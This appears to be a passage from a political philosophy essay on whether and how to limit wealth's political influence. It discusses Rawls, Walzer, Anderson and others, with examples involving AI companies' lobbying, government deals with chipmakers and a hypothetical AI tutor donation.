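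They therefore propose "proportional justice", which limits the ratio between the richest people's resources and the average resources of the poorest group. For the United States, they suggest that nobody's income after taxes and benefits should exceed 29 times the average income of the bottom fifth. If the bottom fifth averaged $20,000, the limit would be $580,000. Wealth would need a separate ratio.

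They claim that this avoids the incentive objection, because the rich may become richer as long as the poor do too. This is true of the rich as a group but hardly of any one rich person. The limit rises by $29,000 only if the average income of the bottom fifth rises by $1,000, which costs $25 billion a year if that group contains 25 million households. A person at the limit cannot raise it by working harder, so she gains no more from earning another dollar than she would under a fixed ceiling.

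The figure of 29 is also much less certain than it looks. Caranti and Alì rely on research about money and influence, and describe Gilens and Page's study as among the most solid. But the doubts about that study apply here too, and the incomes of its affluent group are far below those at issue. A defensible ratio also depends on how well other rules work. In the invented formula, a ratio of about 30 keeps the influence ratio at two if *b* is 0.2, but if *b* were 0.1, a ratio of 1,000 would have the same effect.

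On the main question, however, Caranti and Alì seem to be right, and Robeyns has moved towards them. In *Why Limitarianism?* (2023), she agrees that large inequalities undermine political equality, and that this may be a reason to set the limit relative to what others have. She adds that raising the incomes of the poor would do little by itself, since they would mostly spend the money on their own needs or make very small donations. A government that wants to narrow the gap in political influence would therefore have to rely heavily on limiting the wealth of the richest.

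### Could limits make capture more likely?

Freiman (2012) argues in *Equal Political Liberties* that limits on wealth could make political inequality worse. A person needs both the means and a motive to capture the state for private gain. Economic equality reduces the means, but the taxes that produce it increase the motive.

If a government can tax someone $1 million, control over that decision is worth up to $1 million to her. If it can tax her $2 million, control is worth up to twice as much, and paying $1.5 million for lobbyists and tax lawyers becomes a good investment. Freiman compares this with a bar where customers tip the bartender in return for free drinks. If the owner doubles the price of drinks, customers have even more reason to bribe the bartender. Governments usually discourage harmful behaviour, such as pollution, by taxing it, but a tax on wealth falls on people who obey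 the rules and spares those who get an exemption.

Freiman adds that if high taxes make building a company less rewarding, ambitious people may turn from business to politics and put more effort into getting favours from the state. He does not claim to have proved that limits on wealth fail, and he leaves their overall effect to social science.

The campaign against the American estate tax fits his argument, since a tax on large fortunes gave rich families a strong reason to organise. But people also seek favours other than tax loopholes. Suppose a company's owner wants a subsidy that would add $10 million to her taxable income. She keeps $8 million if the tax rate is 20 percent, but only $3 million if it is 70 percent. Higher taxes therefore reduce the value of many other favours, even though they make loopholes more valuable. Leading the Future's donors cared about AI regulation, and a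 lower tax on wealth would not have removed that motive.

Concentrated ownership also creates a motive for capture. A law that raises the value of a company's shares by 1 percent is worth $1 billion to someone who owns $100 billion of them, and $100 to someone who owns $10,000. The first owner will hire lobbyists, while the second probably won't lobby at all. Freiman himself cites the economist Mancur Olson's point that small, prosperous groups organise much more easily than taxpayers or consumers. By that reasoning, spreading ownership should weaken the motive for capture as well as the means. The danger Freiman describes is probably greatest when a government imposes a high tax on people who are already very rich, because they have both the motive and the money to fight it.

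### Would a just society need limits at all?

Freiman's other argument concerns Rawls's method. When Rawls compared kinds of economy, he assumed *strict compliance*, meaning that nearly everyone accepts and follows the principles of justice. But people who use their wealth to capture the state violate those principles. Freiman argues that the rich would not do this in a society of just people, so a welfare state could not fail for that reason. If we instead assume that some people are selfish, we can no longer assume that measures to equalise wealth will succeed, because selfish people will try to undermine them too.

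Claassen and Herzog reject the idea that power matters only in unjust societies. Any account of a just distribution of wealth also implies a distribution of power, which could preserve the just society or undermine it. They hold that a theory of justice must at least avoid recommending arrangements that would destroy themselves over time.

Freiman could reply that such arrangements destroy themselves only if people stop behaving justly. But some of the effects can occur even if everyone behaves justly. Ministers might keep a tax low to avoid losing investment. A billionaire might sincerely believe that light regulation of AI is best for everyone and spend a fortune on honest advertisements that say so. She isn't capturing the state for private gain, and she may be right.

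The billionaire still has a far better chance of influencing the law than an equally gifted and motivated bus driver. Rawls's guarantee forbids that inequality, even if she never uses her advantage. Freiman shows that *capture* cannot occur among perfectly just people, but unequal chances of influence can. So even a just society would need to limit either what fortunes can do in politics or how large they can become.

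## Is conversion the right thing to object to?

Governments can use insulation and dispersion to stop people from turning wealth into political power. Neither does much to protect a warehouse worker whose manager can fire her for supporting the wrong candidate, because her employer already has power over her without influencing any official.

### Power inside the economy

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most Americans work under a kind of government, run by their employer. It gives almost everyone a manager whom they must obey. It may read people's email, tell them how to dress and punish them for their political activity. It cannot imprison anyone, so its usual punishment is to fire them, which Anderson compares to exile.

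Anderson defines government as existing wherever some people have the authority to give others orders and back them with sanctions. She calls it *private* if the people under it have no say in how it operates and, outside a few narrow circumstances, no right to have their interests considered. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors to its workers' homes and paid its wage of $5 a day only to those who kept their homes clean and did not drink. Employers rarely inspect homes now, but Anderson reports that only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty.

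The philosopher Thomas Christiano explains in a chapter of *Wealth and Power*, edited by Bennett and colleagues, that power in a market depends mainly on how easily each side can walk away. When one of a company's 500 employees resigns, the company loses 0.2 percent of its staff, but she may lose all her income.

Christiano also distinguishes *collaborative* power, which people have because they can do something others want, from *conflictual* power, which lets them gain at others' expense. Suppose a translation agency relies on an AI company's system. The company has collaborative power because its system is good. If the agency has no other supplier, the company also has conflictual power, because it can triple the price and keep the customer. Christiano admits that he cannot fully define the difference, but the ability to mark up prices is a good sign of conflictual power.

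His remedy for workers is a share in running the company. In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 workers. In larger companies they generally elect half, though the owners have the tie-breaking vote. The research Christiano cites associates this system with modest gains in productivity and much less conflict between workers and owners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* treats such companies as something a democratic economy could build on.

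Mayer, in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, denies that employees have a moral right to a vote at work. He accepts that the adult residents of a territory have a right to political equality, but he thinks companies are different because employees submit to a boss voluntarily. Anderson answers that most people who leave one boss can only go to another. Mayer's argument is more convincing for a programmer with three job offers than for a cleaner with none. It would weaken for both if AI systems took over much of their work.

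Walzer used the company town of Pullman to show that owning a factory is also a form of government, so he can accept most of Anderson's argument. Rawls said much less about such questions. Norman (2015), in *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance*, estimates that they take up only about 5 percent of the pages in Rawls's two most relevant books.

Still, the fair-value guarantee gives followers of Rawls a reason to care about workplaces. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, recalls Adam Smith's fear that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations will become unable to judge his country's interests. She also cites a 1960s study by Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba, which found that in all five countries surveyed, people whose opinions were welcome at work felt more competent as citizens. This may be because confident people get jobs in which managers consult them. But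 if the work causes the difference, it affects the political skill and motivation that Rawls's guarantee takes as its starting point.

Employers can also use their power over workers for political ends. In another chapter of the volume, Emma Saunders-Hastings cites research by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez showing that managers see mobilising their employees as an important way to influence elections and policy. This is conversion by leverage, and both Rawls and Walzer can object to it.

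But a worker whose boss humiliates her has a complaint even if he never mentions politics. Niko Kolodny thinks that unequal power at work is much less objectionable if a democratic state regulates it and all citizens have an equal opportunity to influence that state. Arneson, writing in the same volume, asks why this should comfort a worker with a tyrannical boss if the state's laws do nothing to help her. His doubt seems justified, because equal political influence lets her seek better laws but doesn't protect her unless they are passed. Even if wealth gave no one political influence, Anderson's problem would remain largely unsolved.

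### Inequality without rule

Arneson's chapter distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. *Relational* egalitarians want people to live as equals, without some ruling over others. *Welfarist* egalitarians want people's lives to go well and good lives to be fairly distributed. They object to hierarchy only when it makes lives worse.

The difference is clearest in the gap between rich and poor countries, which Arneson also raised against Walzer. Suppose people in a rich democracy live to 82 on average and people in a poor one live to 60, and the rich country could close much of the gap at little cost. A relational egalitarian may find no injustice here, because the rich country does not control the poor one. A welfarist would say the shorter lives are reason enough to act.

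If most of the profits from AI go to a few countries, strict campaign finance laws in those countries will not help people elsewhere. The welfarist is right about this case, and an objection to conversion cannot explain why. Rawls applied the difference principle to inequalities within a society, but he did not extend it to inequalities between societies.

### Why single out wealth?

Other critics think that objecting to wealth in politics condemns too much, or at least singles out one source of influence among many. Law & Liberty's *A Bad Season for Campaign Finance Reformers* points out that Jeb Bush raised more money early in his presidential campaign than any other Republican and left the race without winning a primary. It argues that celebrity, universities and the media can have more influence than money.

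In his chapter for Bennett and colleagues, Brian Kogelmann adds free time and knowledge as sources of political inequality. He imagines two voters with similar incomes and the same social standing. Cassidy has no children and spends her evenings reading about politics, while Dupree is a single parent who has no time for it. Their representative has more reason to please Cassidy, because she will notice if he votes against her interests. Political inequality could therefore persist even if everyone had the same amount of money.

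But not every advantage is unfair. Ryan Pevnick, writing in New Rambler Review, gives the example of Richard Hasen, a law professor who argues for roughly equal political power. If Hasen's book persuaded the country, he would have far more influence than most people, and there would be nothing wrong with that. Kogelmann agrees that good arguments and expert analysis may bring influence. Yet he defines political equality as freedom from influence based on wealth, social rank or *political knowledge*, which seems to rule out the expert influence he had just accepted. It would be simpler to say that Dupree lacks a fair chance to learn. Childcare and good public news would remedy that without limiting how much Cassidy reads.

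Wealth deserves special attention because it can buy most of the other advantages. Cassidy may have 30 free hours a week when Dupree has 2, but she can never have more than 168. At $50 an hour, $1 million buys 20,000 hours of other people's work, about as much as ten people do in a year. Money also pays for tutors, publicity and experts, whereas someone who knows a lot about tax law cannot easily exchange that knowledge for a television station.

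Rawls and Walzer treat fame differently. Suppose a film star gets a private meeting with a minister only because the minister likes her films. Under Walzer's rule, this is wrong because acting well is no reason for political influence. Rawls's guarantee compares people of different classes, so it gives no clear grounds for objecting if actors come equally from rich and poor families. Walzer's theory is therefore less open than Rawls's to the charge of singling out wealth, though it also requires society to defend many more boundaries.

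Some kinds of power are worse to sell than others, so the objection to conversion needs another refinement. Pevnick separates *formal* power, such as a citizen's or judge's vote, from *informal* power, the ability to get other people to use their formal power. He imagines Rupert Murdoch offering all candidates free airtime in return for the right to cast 5,000 votes. This seems much worse than letting rich people spend more on advertising, even if both make political debate livelier. Satz explains that selling a vote is wrong even when buyer and seller both gain, because voting is how a community decides things together, and so voters do not fully own their votes as individuals. Lawmakers can therefore forbid any sale of formal power, but for informal power they have to consider how large the inequality is and where it came from.

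### Do good causes excuse rich donors?

Saunders-Hastings argues that good results do not excuse undemocratic influence. In her view, using economic power is undemocratic if it gives rich people a disproportionate say over society's aims, or lets them undermine aims that citizens have chosen. This is true even if the rich acquired their money justly. According to *Doing Good and Doing Well* in the Claremont Review of Books, her book on philanthropy starts from a presumption against letting the very rich control matters of common concern.

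The presumption does not rule out all large gifts. Andrew Carnegie generally paid to build public libraries but not to run them, so his gifts could last only if each town decided its library was worth paying for. In Detroit's bankruptcy, by contrast, foundations helped save city workers' pensions on condition that the city transfer its art museum to an independent nonprofit. The pensioners gained, but the public permanently gave up control of the museum. Saunders-Hastings also discusses the Broad Center, a private foundation's project that trained leaders for urban public schools. The center could change education policy through officials without appealing to voters.

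She suggests a rough test of publicity, based on whether donors are trying to persuade the public or bypass it. According to *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Lechterman is stricter about matters of basic justice, which he holds private donors should not decide at all, however well they perform.

Someone who values democracy only for its results will disagree with both Rawls and Walzer. Arneson imagines a rich country in which poorer voters oppose immigration because they fear for their jobs and culture. Wealthy citizens use their greater influence to get looser border rules, which greatly improve the lives of poor migrants. A welfarist egalitarian who gives migrants' lives the same weight as citizens' should welcome this. Arneson, who leans towards that view, adds that rich people's influence can sometimes restrain a majority that always outvotes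 the same minority.

His example shows that unequal influence can do good, but not that a country should permit it, because a rule has to cover all donors. Suppose donors change ten laws, and six of the changes each raise welfare by 10 units while the other four each lower it by 20. Most of the changes help, but society ends up 20 units worse off. Large mistakes are especially likely where the donors' own fortunes are at stake, because they have a reason to believe what suits them.

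In 2026, AI money funded both sides of the argument over regulation, which makes it a good test of whether the objection to such spending depends on the cause. Rawls and Walzer would object to both groups of donors, whichever had the better policy.

Rawls allowed limits on one basic liberty to protect the others, so he might make a narrow exception for unequal influence if it were the only way to stop, for example, mass surveillance of citizens.

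Saunders-Hastings's publicity test also counts against both groups, because most of their advertisements were not about AI and so did not try to persuade the public about it.

Only an instrumentalist would let the cause decide whether the spending is objectionable, and they would first have to answer the question that divided the donors. Competing campaigns might help voters answer it if they explained the dispute. Advertisements about other subjects cannot do that, so even an instrumentalist has less reason to welcome this money than Arneson's example suggests.

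Using economic power for a good cause is harder to judge when the fairness of elections is in dispute. In 2021 Major League Baseball moved its All-Star Game out of Georgia after the state passed a new voting law. Critics accused the league of using economic power to override elected legislators. But if the law made elections less fair, the legislators had a weaker claim to deference. Saunders-Hastings sees strong reasons against letting companies decide for themselves which laws are legitimate. Her publicity test helps somewhat, since everyone could see what the league had done and argue about it.

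### When political power brings wealth

Walzer objected to officials who use their positions to get rich, but governments can also enrich companies without anyone taking a bribe. Contracts are the most ordinary way. Satz notes that in 2009 the United States had more private military contractors than soldiers in Afghanistan. A government can also help one company by punishing another. When the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, rival AI developers stood to gain the business Anthropic lost.

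A more direct case involved Intel, an American company that makes chips for AI and other computing. In August 2025 Donald Trump demanded that its chief executive resign over his ties to Chinese companies. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to give the US government nearly 10 percent of its shares in return for $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded it but not yet paid. The chief executive kept his job. Trump's demand may not have affected the deal, but Intel was negotiating with a government that could withhold the money and had just called for the chief executive's removal.

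The government now gains when Intel does, although the shares belong to the public and don't make any official rich. If a decision about tariffs or contracts adds $20 billion to Intel's value, the public stake rises by almost $2 billion, so officials have a reason to favour Intel over a rival with better chips.

In the same month, two other chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chip sales in China in return for export licences. Walzer's list of things that money should not buy includes official decisions. The payment does not make the chips safer if they endanger national security, and if they pose no danger, the government has no security reason to refuse the licences.

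Some critics conclude that barriers between wealth and politics are dangerous, because government officials have to enforce them. Norman notes that regulatory agencies, rather than legislators, now make most of the law in market democracies. Arneson describes how incumbents can use their offices to gain one electoral advantage after another, until rivals have no real chance. Private fortunes can then help check the government, since opposition parties and newspapers need money that it does not control. Anthropic, for example, had the money to fight the government in court, which a small supplier might have lacked.

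The danger is real, but many barriers reduce officials' power. If a law requires open bidding for contracts, sets the terms of subsidies in advance and forbids payment for licences, officials have fewer favours to offer. Thousands of independent businesses, unions and small donors can also act as a counterweight to the government. They are harder to win over than the owners of a few enormous fortunes, who may decide that siding with the government is more profitable. The Intel deal is therefore a reason to build barriers in both directions, and to write them as fixed rules wherever possible.

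### One system with several uses

All this assumes that we can tell economic power from political power. AI is making that harder, because the same family of models can be a product, a source of news and a tool of government. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sold subscriptions to its assistant, Grok. It also built Grok into X, the social network it owned, where people asked it whether news stories were true. That July, xAI won a contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the Department of Defense.

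Bennett and colleagues draw the line between private and public life according to which norms apply, rather than by sorting whole organisations onto one side or the other. People may pursue their own interests when they trade, but they should serve the public interest when they govern. On this approach, xAI may set subscription prices as it likes, but it needs a better reason than profit when it decides how Grok describes a candidate or what officials may use Grok for.

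Objecting to the conversion of economic advantage into political control works for a company that owns a factory and a newspaper, because different people usually make the decisions for each. But an AI developer can affect every use of a model at once by changing it. Suppose it retrains the model to give shorter answers, purely to save money. Subscribers hardly notice, but the change has two political effects: news summaries leave out the smaller parties, and people who ask a benefits office about a refusal no longer hear that they can appeal.

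Similarly, safeguards that Anthropic had built for the general public limited what a federal health agency could do with Claude. A government can prevent this by insisting on its own version of a model, which the developer may not alter without permission. Applying the same remedy to news would be dangerous, because officials would then control what citizens read. We can still use the distinction between economic and political power to judge a developer's reasons, but we can no longer use it to identify which decisions will have political effects.

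### A free tutor with one condition

A hypothetical case shows how the theories differ. The founder of an AI company, who used to be an excellent maths teacher, offers a poor school district an AI tutor worth $20 million over ten years. In return, the district must teach the maths curriculum she wrote. A good trial has found that children learn more with her curriculum and tutor than they do now.

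| View | What worries it | What the district should do |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Children losing out | Accept now and keep checking the results |
| Walzer | Money deciding what schools teach | Judge the curriculum without knowing about the gift |
| Rawls | Equally able teachers having no such chance | Let any teacher compete, with public money to develop entries |
| Anderson | Teachers and parents having no say | Give them a vote and a right to cancel |

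If the founder gets her way because she understands teaching, Walzer has no objection. But nobody can tell whether the district wants her curriculum or her money. Teachers could settle this by comparing several curricula without being told who wrote each one or that the founder had offered money. If they chose hers, the district could accept the gift in good conscience.

That would not satisfy Rawls. An equally talented teacher without a fortune might never have got her curriculum in front of the district. An open competition would give her a fairer chance, but it might make the children wait two years. Rawls would not let the children's gains outweigh the fair value of the political liberties. Still, one gift to one district hardly destroys *roughly* equal chances across a country. His theory gives better guidance to a state legislature deciding whether to allow thousands of such gifts than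 to a district considering one.

Walzer's advice is probably the best for this district, with a right to cancel added to meet Anderson's concern. A blind comparison takes a few weeks, so the children lose little. The right to cancel matters more over time, because after five years of lessons built around the tutor, the founder could ask for much more than a maths curriculum.
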